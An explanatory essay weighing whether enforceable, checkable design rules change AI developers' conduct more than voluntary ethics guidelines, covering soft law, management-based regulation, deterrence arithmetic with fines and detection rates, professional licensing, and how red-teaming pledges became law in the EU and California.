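# Do enforceable design rules change AI developers' behaviour more than voluntary ethics guidelines?

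## What guidelines and design rules are, and what counts as a change in behaviour

AI ethics guidelines are published principles, codes and pledges on how people ought to develop artificial intelligence. Companies, governments and professional bodies have issued hundreds of them, most since 2016, and ignoring them carries no legal penalty. Critics want to replace them with design rules, which are requirements on what an AI system must or must not do that an outsider can test and a public authority can enforce. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about the factual question of which does more to change what AI developers do.

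A *voluntary guideline* is a published principle, code or pledge on how to develop AI, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. Lawyers class such texts as "soft law". Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University define soft law in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* as a programme that creates substantial expectations which government cannot directly enforce. Public bodies also create voluntary guidelines, and were responsible for 36% of the AI programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's database.

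A *design rule* is a requirement on what a system must or must not do, or on how a company must build it. The rule is *checkable* if someone outside the development team can test whether the company met it, and a second tester would get the same answer. It is *enforceable* if an authority can investigate and impose a penalty or an order. A *developer* is an individual who builds AI systems, not the company. Professional bodies write codes for individuals, while authorities usually fine companies, so a measure can apply to one without applying to the other.

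### Binding, specific and checkable

A voluntary guideline can be more precise than a law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on international agreements, places rules on three scales, and a rule can be high on one and low on another. The scales are obligation (whether the rule is legally binding), precision (whether its wording makes clear what conduct it requires) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it).

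Abbott and colleagues give the Sherman Act, the founding statute of US antitrust law, as an example of a vague law. It binds companies and courts enforce it, but its wording is loose, so the courts have had to work out what it forbids. Abbott and colleagues regard this as a common and effective response to uncertainty, which counts against critics who treat vagueness as proof of weakness. An AI law could take the same form. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" (frontier AI being the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) as an example of a high-level principle that a legislature might make mandatory.

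Technical standards, by contrast, can be exact in every detail without being legally binding. Companies follow them anyway, often because each expects the others to do the same. One AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists as soft law.

Abbott and colleagues cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer as an example of precise rules that nobody has much power to enforce. The protocol's obligations were detailed and legally binding, but the states that signed it gave no outside body significant authority to apply them. Enforcement is a matter of degree even here, because the parties later added a non-compliance procedure that fell short of a court but still seems to have had some influence on conduct.

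Checkability, which is not one of the three scales, depends on what outsiders have access to as well as on how precisely a rule is worded. Schuett and colleagues give as an example of a specific rule that companies must fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Although the rule is clear, someone who can only use the finished model may be unable to tell whether the company followed it without the training records. By contrast, anyone with a web browser can check whether a company has followed a rule to publish a safety policy, even if the rule doesn't say what the policy must contain.

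This complicates any claim that "law worked where ethics failed". The law may have been more specific than the guideline or easier to check, and either difference could explain the result even if the threat of a penalty had no effect.

### What a rule can fix

Rules also differ in which part of a company's work they constrain. A rule for software that ranks job applicants could prescribe a feature, such as not using applicants' photographs. It could set a result, such as selecting women at no less than a stated fraction of the rate at which the software selects men. It could require a management process, in which the company must write a plan for finding and correcting bias, follow the plan and keep records. Or it could require disclosure, for instance of the results of a yearly *bias audit*, a test that compares how an automated tool treats groups such as men and women.

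The usual way to sort these rules comes from Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A company plans, acts and produces output, and a regulator can step in at any of the three stages. Rules on management apply at the planning stage, rules on features or prescribed steps at the acting stage, and rules on results at the output stage. Coglianese and Lazer give disclosure no stage of its own. When lawmakers only want the public to have the information, disclosure is the goal itself. When lawmakers hope that gathering the information will lead managers to improve their conduct, Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as an elementary form of management regulation. For AI it deserves separate treatment, because some of the early laws, including New York City's audit law for hiring software, rely heavily on it.

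An inspector can fairly easily check whether a product has a prescribed feature, but Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A rule that prescribes a result lets the company choose its own method, which helps only if somebody can measure the result. Coglianese and Lazer consider management rules most suitable where companies differ a lot and regulators find outputs hard to monitor. Both conditions plausibly hold for much of AI.

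Their account of American meat processing shows how such a scheme works. Regulations from 1996 require each company to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and decide in advance what to do when a reading goes over the limit. The government does not approve the plan beforehand. Its inspectors may review the plan and the records, take their own samples, and find the company in violation if the plan is inadequate or contaminated food leaves the plant.

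A closely related legal scheme is *enforced self-regulation*, in which companies write their own rules and an authority can penalise them for breaking those rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI companies, is an example. Sources differ on whether this is the same as management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer say only that the two are similar, while *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) treats the terms as synonyms. The difference matters in practice because a duty to have a plan is weaker than a duty to follow it.

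### From guidelines to laws

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI and found that 88% of them had appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency featured in 73 of the documents and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle featured in all of them. The issuers agreed less than these figures suggest. On transparency, some wanted companies to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose the system's limitations or the money invested in it. Only three documents specifically addressed developers or designers outside the issuing organisation, while 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees.

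The Arizona State database is broader and has a higher total, with 634 AI soft law programmes from 2001 to 2019. *Soft law 2.0* classifies only 158 of them as sets of principles, 344 as recommendations or strategies, and 60 as standards. According to Brookings, only about 30% publicly mention a mechanism for enforcement or implementation, although some companies may have internal procedures they don't publicise. The high point of the period was probably 2019, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles and an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, called its guidelines a "clear benchmark" for judging the development of AI.

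Binding law followed quickly in Europe. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The older guidelines still had influence, since the Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Elsewhere, governments have been slower to turn to law. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, surveyed 135 countries and jurisdictions using data up to September 2025, and classed 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks as non-binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts sixteen instruments in the United Kingdom. Twelve are soft law or otherwise non-binding, and the only two binding ones cover particular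 sectors. Most governments have added a few laws to a large stock of guidelines, so a company will often face both.

### Four levels of change

"Changing behaviour" can mean at least four things, and a study that measures one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The lowest level is what developers say they would do. A researcher describes a situation, perhaps a manager who wants to ship the hiring software before anyone has tested it for bias, and asks developers how they would respond. The second level is *formal compliance*, which means meeting the wording of a requirement, such as by running the audit and posting the result. The third is a change in the product, such as the software ranking applicants differently. The highest is the effect on people, such as whether qualified applicants who used to be rejected now get interviews.

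Change at one level does not guarantee change at the next. A developer may intend to test for bias but never have the time. A company may publish an audit that shows a large gap between men and women but leave the software unchanged, or it may fix the software only for employers to ignore the new rankings. A later level can also change without an earlier one, as when a company breaks a rule by never filing the required report but still serves the rule's purpose by fixing its product.

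*Substantive change* is a change in the product or its effects that serves the purpose of the requirement. *Symbolic compliance* is the use of policies, documents or offices that signal compliance while the underlying work stays the same. An outsider who sees only a company's documents cannot tell which it is doing, because companies have the documents in both cases.

Scholars of regulation are reasonably strict about these distinctions. Coglianese and Lazer use "effectiveness" only for a rule's impact on the social goal it is meant to serve, which leaves open whether the benefit is worth the cost. Abbott and colleagues exclude compliance from their definition of legalization, because if obedience is part of what "law" means, no one can ask whether law produces it. Writing on AI governance is often looser. Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were implementing their own AI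 frameworks in 55% of the cases where a framework was active. That figure could easily be mistaken for a measure of whether AI rules work, but the index does not assess the conduct of companies or the design of individual systems, so it does not measure even formal compliance by the companies that build them.

### Why the comparison is hard

The ideal test would randomly assign companies to a guideline, a law or neither, and compare their products some years later. No government will run that test, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing different companies or different dates. Three problems recur in these comparisons.

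Companies that sign pledges differ from those that do not. A company that already tests its models gives up little by promising to test them, so signatories' good conduct may predate the pledge. *Soft law 2.0* lists several motives for signing, including reputation, access to insurance or grants, and the wish to avoid a stricter law. It cites the video game publishers who set up their own age ratings to keep government out of their sector. If a voluntary code works because companies want to avoid a law, some of its effect comes from the threat of legislation.

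Timing also makes a law's effect hard to measure. Many companies will start to adapt when a law looks likely to pass, long before anyone can fine them. The EU's AI Act will take full effect seven years after it was proposed. A researcher who compares conduct just before and just after a legal deadline will miss these early changes and underestimate the law's effect. The researcher could also overestimate it, if companies would have made the same changes anyway because their customers wanted them. Postponements, like those in the 2026 amendments, make it even less clear which dates to compare.

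Public sources show only what somebody has disclosed, and laws and pledges can change how much companies disclose. Companies that must report failures by law will seem to fail more often than companies with no such duty, even if both fail equally often, because unreported failures can leave no public trace. Counting published policies is also unreliable, because it counts what companies write and misses what they do without announcing it. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing products directly, but they need either the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

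### Four positions

The evidence leaves room for disagreement, and most writers hold something close to one of four views. Some put rules first, because they think a company with commercial reasons to cut corners will change its products only when outsiders can test them and an authority can punish failures. Others put guidelines first, as Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* does. They argue that AI changes faster than legislatures can write rules, and that flexible codes can work if they have legitimacy and some credible indirect means of enforcement. Sceptics about both expect companies to respond to a code or a statute with the same policies and committees, and carry on as before. Supporters of enforced self-regulation want companies to write the detailed rules, because companies know the technology best, and an authority to penalise those that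 break them.

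## The case for enforceable, checkable rules

Supporters of binding rules seldom set out their argument in full, but most of their texts rely on some or all of five claims:

1. Ethical principles are too abstract to settle a design decision.
2. Competition punishes a company that takes costly care on its own.
3. A checkable rule lets outsiders detect a breach.
4. If an authority can detect breaches and penalise them, compliance becomes the better choice for the company.
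5. Companies therefore change how they build AI.

Some of the writers discussed here accept this account of why guidelines fail but doubt that laws would do much better.

### Principles leave the design decision open

Suppose developers promise that their hiring software will be "fair". This could mean that it shortlists men and women at equal rates, or that it gives equally qualified applicants the same chance. If male and female applicants differ on average in whatever the software counts as a qualification, the developers can't do both. The promise doesn't specify which to choose, so two companies could both keep it and build very different products. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people with different political and philosophical beliefs can sincerely interpret them in conflicting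 ways.

Mittelstadt adds that wide agreement on a principle does not justify any particular way of measuring it, because someone has to make a new value judgement at each step from the principle to the technical requirement. The guidelines offer little help with those steps. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines and found technical explanations in only two. Neither Microsoft's 75-word principles nor the longest document, 108,092 words from the engineers' association IEEE, explained how to implement anything technically.

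Principles can also conflict. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, complain that most codes ignore this and that the rest offer little beyond advice to ask an ethics expert. They would use human rights law as the standard instead, partly because courts already have a method for resolving such conflicts. A court asks whether a restriction on a right has a basis in law, whether it serves a recognised purpose such as public safety, and whether it goes further than necessary. Past rulings show what the method requires in particular cases. This is an advantage over a list of values, although rulings on privacy or free expression will not specify which selection rate a developer should aim for.

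Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a Service*, think critics who call ethical principles too abstract misunderstand what principles are for. They compare principles to a constitution, which isn't expected to regulate medical appliances. They also reviewed the tools meant to turn principles into practice, and judged almost all of them either so flexible that a company can pick the reading that suits it, or too strict to fit the context. Someone therefore still has to write the detailed rules. But detailed rules can be voluntary, as technical standards are, so the need for detail is not itself a reason to make them binding.

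### The social dilemma

Most supporters of enforceable rules base their case on competition. *The social dilemma in AI development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) begins with the example of developers who find, late in a project, that their hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing it may lower its performance. They tell their managers, who are indifferent or even threaten to replace them. Strümke and colleagues drew this example from many conversations with developers who approached them at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs. These conversations are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is.

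Ethical AI development can be described as a social dilemma, a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but each individual would lose so much by doing so that they refrain. Companies face a dilemma of their own, because one that takes on the cost of ethical development may lose ground to competitors that don't.

In a simple example, two companies sell competing hiring software, and each decides whether to take care, by paying for thorough testing and repairs, or to shirk. The table gives one company's profit, and the other company's position is identical.

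| | Rival takes care | Rival shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Company takes care** | 4 | 1 |
| **Company shirks** | 6 | 2 |

Each company earns more by shirking whatever its rival does. It earns 6 instead of 4 if the rival takes care, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival shirks. Both companies therefore shirk and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 4 each by both taking care. Signing a guideline doesn't change these payoffs unless somebody rewards a company for keeping its word or punishes it for breaking it.

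The AI market plausibly looks like this. Yeung and colleagues point out that the first company to reach a global market often gains a lasting lead, because some products become more valuable as more people use them. Hagendorff adds that rivalry between countries makes ethical precautions look like obstacles, and quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck's remark that ethics "plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane".

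The numbers could be different, though. If customers avoided companies that cut corners, the lone shirker might earn 3 instead of 6, and two careful companies would then stay careful without any law. Two companies that both shirked would still be stuck, because neither could gain by changing alone. Strümke and colleagues concede that ethical development is sometimes a competitive advantage. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports interviews with people who work in AI assurance, the business of testing and certifying AI systems. The researchers concluded that reputation and customer trust may lead companies to adopt assurance voluntarily. Mittelstadt argues that reputational risk matters only while the public remembers. Customer pressure may also fail to protect people who aren't customers. Employers buy hiring software, for example, and the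 applicants it wrongly rejects have no say in the purchase.

Voluntary rules have worked in a few industries. Yeung and colleagues give the example of American nuclear operators, who formed a "community of shared fate" after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Another accident at any plant would have hurt them all, so each had a reason to police the others. AI companies might have the same reason when the risk is a disaster large enough to turn the public against the whole industry, but a biased hiring tool mostly damages the company that sold it.

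If the table is right, companies should want regulation, because a rule that made both take care would raise each one's profit from 2 to 4. Some have asked for it. Yeung and colleagues mention Microsoft's call for a law on facial recognition, but they also describe industry protests that regulation stifles innovation. Hagendorff found Google's requests for legislation vague. Companies that resist may expect to shirk while the other takes care, or may think care would cost them more than the table assumes.

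Hagendorff also argues that guidelines do harm by suggesting to legislators that companies can govern themselves and no law is needed. The European record gives this limited support, because the Commission proposed the AI Act only two years after its own expert group published its guidelines. Any delay they caused there was therefore fairly short.

### Detecting a breach

An authority can penalise a breach only if someone can establish that it happened. A company told to "be fair" can usually find some reading of fairness that it satisfies. A rule that the software must select women at no less than a stated fraction of the rate for men is easier to enforce, because a tester can submit applications and compare the rates. Rees and Müller (2022), in *All that glitters is not gold*, want every set of AI principles to include something measurable. They compared documents from Google, the UK government,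 the EU and the IEEE, and thought that asking for "robust" AI was like telling a human being to be good. A measurable rule may still not capture the ethical aim behind it.

The obvious objection to checkable rules is that companies develop AI in private. Without a company's records, outsiders can't see which worrying test results it set aside, and they may never learn of a model it uses only internally. Even insiders can struggle. Mittelstadt notes that there might be no single person who fully understands a system, and that its faults can rarely be traced to one decision.

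Yeung and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to document their crucial design decisions, keep their test reports and build systems that log their own operation, so that an independent authority could inspect the records. After release, companies would also have to record harmful incidents, including those users report, and review the design in response.

The proposal also shifts the burden of proof. Yeung and colleagues borrow the "safety case" from offshore oil drilling, where the operator must identify every major hazard, choose controls for each, and explain how it will know that they still work. It must then persuade the regulator that its reasoning is sound. The regulator can reject the case or demand a better standard, and later audits the site to check whether the promised controls are working. Employees help prepare the case, and the auditors must consult them.

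Under this arrangement, a company that can't show its evidence doesn't get its case accepted, so secrecy works against it. But the arrangement helps only with systems the regulator knows about, and some safety engineers criticise it. Yeung and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson, who worries about confirmation bias, because a company that has to argue that its system is safe may look for evidence that it is and miss the hazards nobody has thought of. Employees are most likely to know about a hidden system or a suppressed test, but Mittelstadt observes that their incentives discourage whistleblowing, and only two of the 21 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed discussed protecting whistleblowers.

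A shortage of competent outside testers is another obstacle. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Until auditors agree on methods, even a precisely worded rule may not be checkable in practice.

### How large a penalty, and how often

Suppose an authority fines any company it catches shirking, and the fine is 3. Call the chance of catching a breach *p*. A company with a careful rival earns 4 if it also takes care, and expects 6 − 3*p* if it shirks. Care is the better choice only if

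4 > 6 − 3*p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

With a fine of 3, the authority has to catch more than two breaches in three, because the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the 2 that a company gains by shirking alone. A fine of 10 would need a detection rate of just over one in five, while a fine of 2 or less would fail to deter shirking even if the authority caught every breach.

If its rival shirks, a company does better by taking care when 1 > 2 − 3*p*, or *p* > 1/3. So at detection rates between one-third and two-thirds, each company prefers to take care if its rival shirks and to shirk if its rival takes care. The likely result is that one company takes care and the other shirks. Enforcement at this level can therefore change one company's conduct and leave that company worse off. With *p* at one-half, the careful company earns 1, less than the 2 it earned when there was no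 law and both shirked, while the shirker expects 4.5.

Mistaken fines also weaken deterrence. If the authority wrongly fines careful companies with probability *f*, the condition becomes *p* − *f* > 2/3. If it catches 80% of shirkers but also fines 20% of careful companies, the difference is 60 percentage points, below the two-thirds required, so shirking is still more profitable. This strongly favours checkable rules, because inspectors will make more of these mistakes with a vague rule that they interpret differently.

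It also matters whether the fine is capped or set as a share of turnover. Suppose each company initially has a turnover of 30, and both companies' profits and turnover grow in proportion to their size. The next table compares a fine capped at 3 with a fine of 10% of turnover. The two fines are equal at the companies' original size.

| Size of both companies | Gain from shirking alone | Detection rate needed if the fine is capped at 3 | Detection rate needed if the fine is 10% of turnover |
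|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | Above 1/3 | Above 2/3 |
| Original | 2 | Above 2/3 | Above 2/3 |
| Double | 4 | No rate is enough | Above 2/3 |
| Ten times | 20 | No rate is enough | Above 2/3 |

A capped fine is hardest on small companies and stops deterring companies altogether once they reach one and a half times the original size. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the EU AI Act ties its largest fines to worldwide turnover.

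A fine set as a share of turnover has a different weakness. A young AI company may have very little revenue while it races for a market it hopes to dominate later. If its turnover is 5 and it gains 2 by shirking, a 10% fine is only 0.5, too little to deter it even if it is certain to be caught. A law can cover both cases by setting the fine at a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is higher.

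Some companies will still treat fines as a cost of doing business. With a fine of 3 and a detection rate of one-half, a shirker pays 1.5 on average and still comes out ahead. An authority therefore needs powers besides fines. An order to withdraw the software could wipe out the shirker's profit, reducing its expected profit to 6 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the detection rate. If its rival is careful, being careful is then more profitable than shirking at any detection rate above one-third. This holds for companies of every size because the order takes away the whole profit. Yeung and colleagues would require companies to redesign systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and to abandon a proposed design if the threat is disproportionate. Their scheme would also allow the most sensitive systems, such as facial recognition for governments, to be licensed before use, so the authority would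 not have to catch the fault afterwards.

The objection that regulators will be weak is harder to answer. An authority may lack the staff or expertise to catch two breaches in three. Its officials may also act out of self-interest and go easy on an industry that lobbies their political masters or might one day employ them. Anyone who expects companies to ignore ethical codes out of self-interest has to explain why officials would be different. One reply, published in ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, is that the same reasoning would justify abolishing the US agencies that regulate medicines and securities, since the industries they oversee probably influence them to some degree. That is a good answer to people who reject all regulation, but it doesn't show that an AI regulator would be strong enough to deter anyone. Ferretti (2022), in *An institutionalist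 approach to AI ethics*, acknowledges this gap, arguing that in many cases government regulation is the best instrument "in principle (if not yet in practice)".

### Licensing developers or regulating companies

Strümke and colleagues agree that guidelines fail, but they doubt that legislation will work either. They expect laws to arrive after the harm, or after bad practice has become customary. They think a law broad enough to cover everything someone might misuse would hold back progress and burden small businesses more than large ones. They also expect companies to look for loopholes in any rules aimed at them.

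Strümke and colleagues model their proposal on medicine. Everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI would need a licence. National professional bodies would keep the registers and maintain a code of conduct, and developers could lose their licences for unethical work. A developer could then refuse to build a discriminatory tool, because any licensed replacement would have to follow the same code. Strümke and colleagues argue that this would also solve the companies' dilemma, since a company can't shirk its ethical responsibilities if no developer will do the unethical work.

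Licensing developers would still rely on law, because only a state can make a licence mandatory. Losing a licence is a penalty, so deterrence would still depend on someone detecting violations. The scheme differs from law in that the profession writes the rules and the individual bears the punishment. It would also be less effective if companies could hire unlicensed developers abroad or give their staff other job titles. Strümke and colleagues recognise the second risk and treat it as something to fix when the profession is set up.

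Mittelstadt also recommends licensing, starting with developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police, but has much less faith in the medical model. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and they have a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal accountability for negligence. AI developers have no equivalent, and they answer to employers whose main duty is to shareholders. A software association such as the IEEE can expel a member, but the member can keep working because the job needs no licence. Mandatory licensing would fix that problem but not the others. Mittelstadt also warns that focusing on unethical individuals distracts from unethical business models. *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn* expresses similar doubts about instilling principles in practitioners, and proposes combining changes to how organisations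 make decisions with binding law.

Ferretti gives the state priority for reasons of political philosophy. Citizens disagree about morality, so controversial principles should come from a democratic process. Governments are also better placed to secure stable compliance and to coordinate. Justice Everywhere's *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI* uses the example of Facebook's automated moderation, where a company decides which speech to remove although people disagree about what is harmful. Where no adequate law exists, Ferretti thinks a company's first duty is to help the government write one, and that it may regulate itself only when that isn't possible.

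Yeung and colleagues also want a public regulator, but they would let companies work out how to comply, an approach known as enforced self-regulation. The scheme's central standard, compliance with human rights, is not strictly checkable, because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a system's interference with privacy is proportionate. The duties to keep logs and test reports are much easier to check.

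Hagendorff is harder to classify because the paper calls for a legal framework, independent audits and complaints bodies that compensate victims, but also recommends moving AI ethics away from checkboxes and towards individual developers' character and sense of responsibility. These proposals are compatible, but relying on character fits poorly with Hagendorff's view that economic incentives easily override ethical commitments, since even virtuous developers face pressure from managers and deadlines.

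### From compliance to changed conduct

So far the two companies have had only two options, but real companies can also do the minimum needed to meet the wording of the rule. The hiring company might tune its software to do well on the auditor's test applications and leave it otherwise unchanged. Suppose this earns 5 against a careful rival and never attracts a fine. The company will then never choose real care, which earns 4, however large the fine for shirking. With a fine of 3 and a detection rate above one-third, it moves from open shirking to formal compliance. The penalty has changed its behaviour, but applicants may be no better off.

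Safety-case regimes try to prevent this with a general duty of care. The operator must do whatever is reasonably practicable to control hazards, so completing the paperwork is no defence if the work behind it was inadequate. This makes compliance somewhat harder to check, because inspectors can disagree about what is reasonably practicable. Yeung and colleagues note that years of court decisions have made the phrase fairly clear in workplace safety. AI regulators would start without such decisions.

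Some evidence suggests that enforcement changes conduct as well as paperwork. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on unethical behaviour at work, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference only when they were part of the organisation's culture and somebody actively enforced them. However, this finding concerns codes within organisations, where a manager can see much of what employees do. It is harder for a public authority to control the organisation itself.

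## The case for voluntary guidelines

Few supporters of voluntary guidelines think publishing a code is enough to change what developers do. Adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, Gary Marchant suggests in a piece for the Carnegie Council that soft law may be the worst form of governance "except for all the others". On this view, guidelines are weak, but a good law may be years away and a hasty one may do harm. Supporters also think guidelines can do some things that penalties can't, such as helping a developer with a case that no rule covers.

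### Speed, and the danger of legislating too early

A company or professional body can write a guideline in months and revise it when the technology changes. Marchant compares AI with nanotechnology, which some people in the mid-2000s insisted only binding law could govern. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to the field. By contrast, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, regularly issues new guidance on subjects such as AI-generated media, according to BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*.

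This comparison slightly favours guidelines because it measures the time taken to write a text rather than the time taken to change a product. A guideline that appears in three months but that developers ignore for five years changes products no sooner than a law that takes five years. Companies can also weaken a guideline as quickly as they can improve it. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, point out that nothing stops a company from switching to a more convenient set of principles. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in 2025.

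A more persuasive argument is that laws can come too early. Marchant thinks legislatures often act before anyone understands the problem or agrees on a solution. Tools for explaining AI decisions show how this could go wrong. Morley and colleagues reviewed 425 sources on building ethical machine learning systems and found that the largest group of tools explained a model's decisions after the fact, during testing. Most of these tools were statistical techniques that did little to help developers give people a meaningful explanation. If a legislature had made the leading tools compulsory in 2019, companies might still be producing those explanations today, and developers would have had less reason to look for better ones.

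This is mainly an objection to laws that prescribe a technique. A law could instead require that rejected applicants be able to understand the decision, though inspectors would find that harder to check.

### Expertise and judgment

Companies also know more than legislators about what their models do and which tests reveal faults. A regulator without that knowledge may forbid something harmless or overlook something dangerous. But companies can exploit this advantage. In *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of a computing journal, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti quotes Javier Ruiz's remark that much of the debate on data ethics is really about avoiding regulation by insisting that the subject is too complex for it. Companies' expertise is a reason to let them help write the rules, as they do under enforced self-regulation, but it doesn't justify leaving those rules unenforced.

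The argument that developers need judgment in cases the law doesn't foresee is harder to answer. *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a hypothetical case in which scientists are building a system to diagnose a dangerous, highly contagious disease. They need a great deal of personal data, which they can't fully anonymise. Asking every patient for consent would delay the system and lead to more deaths, but skipping consent would violate the patients' autonomy. A legislature could settle this case in advance but can't foresee every similar one, and a court could rule only after the scientists had made their choice.

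Floridi (2018), in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, distinguishes "hard ethics", the moral argument that helps to make or change laws, from "soft ethics", which concerns what people ought to do over and above existing law. Laws separate legal actions from illegal ones, but they don't identify the best legal action. For example, a law might require the makers of hiring software to audit it every year but leave them free to sell it to an employer who plans to reject applicants without any human reviewing their applications. Floridi would have the company ask whether it should make that sale. Even a detailed law leaves such gaps. The EU's data protection regulation has 99 articles and 173 explanatory recitals, and Floridi still finds grey areas in the topics it covers.

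Soft ethics depends on decent law. Floridi thinks it would be a mistake to rely on it where governments disregard human rights, and he names China, North Korea and Russia as examples. The same reasoning creates a problem in countries with hardly any AI law, because companies there have little law to go beyond. Yet in 2018 Floridi, whose research Google was funding, suggested that Britain might do better to foster an ethical approach under its existing laws than to pass new ones.

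Three years later, Floridi (2021) concluded in *The End of an Era* that self-regulation had been worth trying but had failed, and that law should replace it, "the sooner, the better". Floridi had sat on two of Google's advisory councils, including a short-lived one on AI ethics in 2019, and came to think that senior managers were unwilling or unable to change deeply rooted habits. This is an insider's judgement of a few famous companies, and it doesn't show how smaller ones behaved. Still, Floridi, a leading defender of soft ethics, now defends it only as an addition to law.

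### Putting principles to work

If principles are too abstract to settle a design decision, one remedy is to "operationalise" them by turning them into questions, procedures and tools that developers use as they work. Morley and colleagues built a grid for this. Its rows are five principles (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability), and its columns are seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after release. Each cell lists tools for applying one principle at one stage. For example, a team making hiring software might look under justice and training data for a way to check whether past managers favoured men. Morley and colleagues meant the grid to prompt discussion and warned against using it as a checklist.

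Technology workers seem to want practical help with ethics. Morley and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of them wanted practical resources for ethical questions. They also cite interviews at five companies where developers knew that ethics might matter but had apparently received no tools for dealing with it.

The proposal in Communications of the ACM divides principles into core ones, such as respect for autonomy, which matter in themselves, and instrumental ones, such as transparency, which matter because they protect the core ones. Developers can therefore trade instrumental principles against each other. For example, a system that advises judges on bail needs to be explainable because defendants must be able to challenge it, but a system that saves energy in a car doesn't, and requiring an explanation could make it less accurate. A checklist called the Box guides developers through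 these choices. Its instructions are to call in an ethics expert when two core principles conflict, as they do in the disease example.

This answers part of the complaint about vagueness, since a developer with the Box at least knows which questions to ask. Neither proposal comes with evidence that teams using it built better products. By 2021, Morley and colleagues had judged most of the available tools either too flexible or too strict. The tools also need support from the rest of the company. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a paper on product managers, describes principles as precursors to policies that specify what particular people should do. It notes that staff who promote ethics run into inertia and unclear mandates when the company measures their performance on other things.

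### Grounds for an objection

Even without an outside authority, a voluntary guideline can change what colleagues may reasonably demand of each other. A developer who calls their company's hiring software unfair may be told that this is a personal opinion. If the company has published a promise of fairness, the developer can cite it, and the manager has to explain why the company is departing from it. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) recommends spreading principles through training, rewards and leadership at every level of a company, partly because this may encourage employees to raise concerns.

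Voluntary guidelines may help developers speak up, but not everyone is in a position to do so. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) cites research by Widder and colleagues finding that the "license to critique" is unevenly distributed within development teams. Google published its AI principles in 2018. Bietti recalls that in 2020 the company abruptly fired Timnit Gebru, one of its AI researchers, over an internal letter about her superiors' resistance to a paper she had co-written.

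Google's principles came out of a successful employee protest. In spring 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work on software for analysing military drone footage. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published the principles days later. Employees can therefore change what a company builds, but Google's did so before they had a guideline to cite.

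### From promise to legal duty

Guidelines can also serve as trial runs for laws. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House, among other things, that both staff and outsiders would "red-team" their models before release, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that such pledges let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action, although the companies' record in keeping them was patchy. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expected that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually need to replace the prototype.

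Parts of the promise have since become law:

- In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report the results of red-team tests on the most powerful models to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies to test general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" in this way and to document the tests. The Act lets them use their own staff. A voluntary code that accompanies it adds outside evaluators, with exceptions.
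- California's SB 53 requires large frontier AI companies to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to follow what they have published.

The use of outside testers would do the most to make AI tests credible, but it is the part of testing that has become least binding. Europe now requires testing by law but leaves the use of outsiders partly voluntary. California mainly requires developers to disclose their use of outside testers and to keep to what they disclose.

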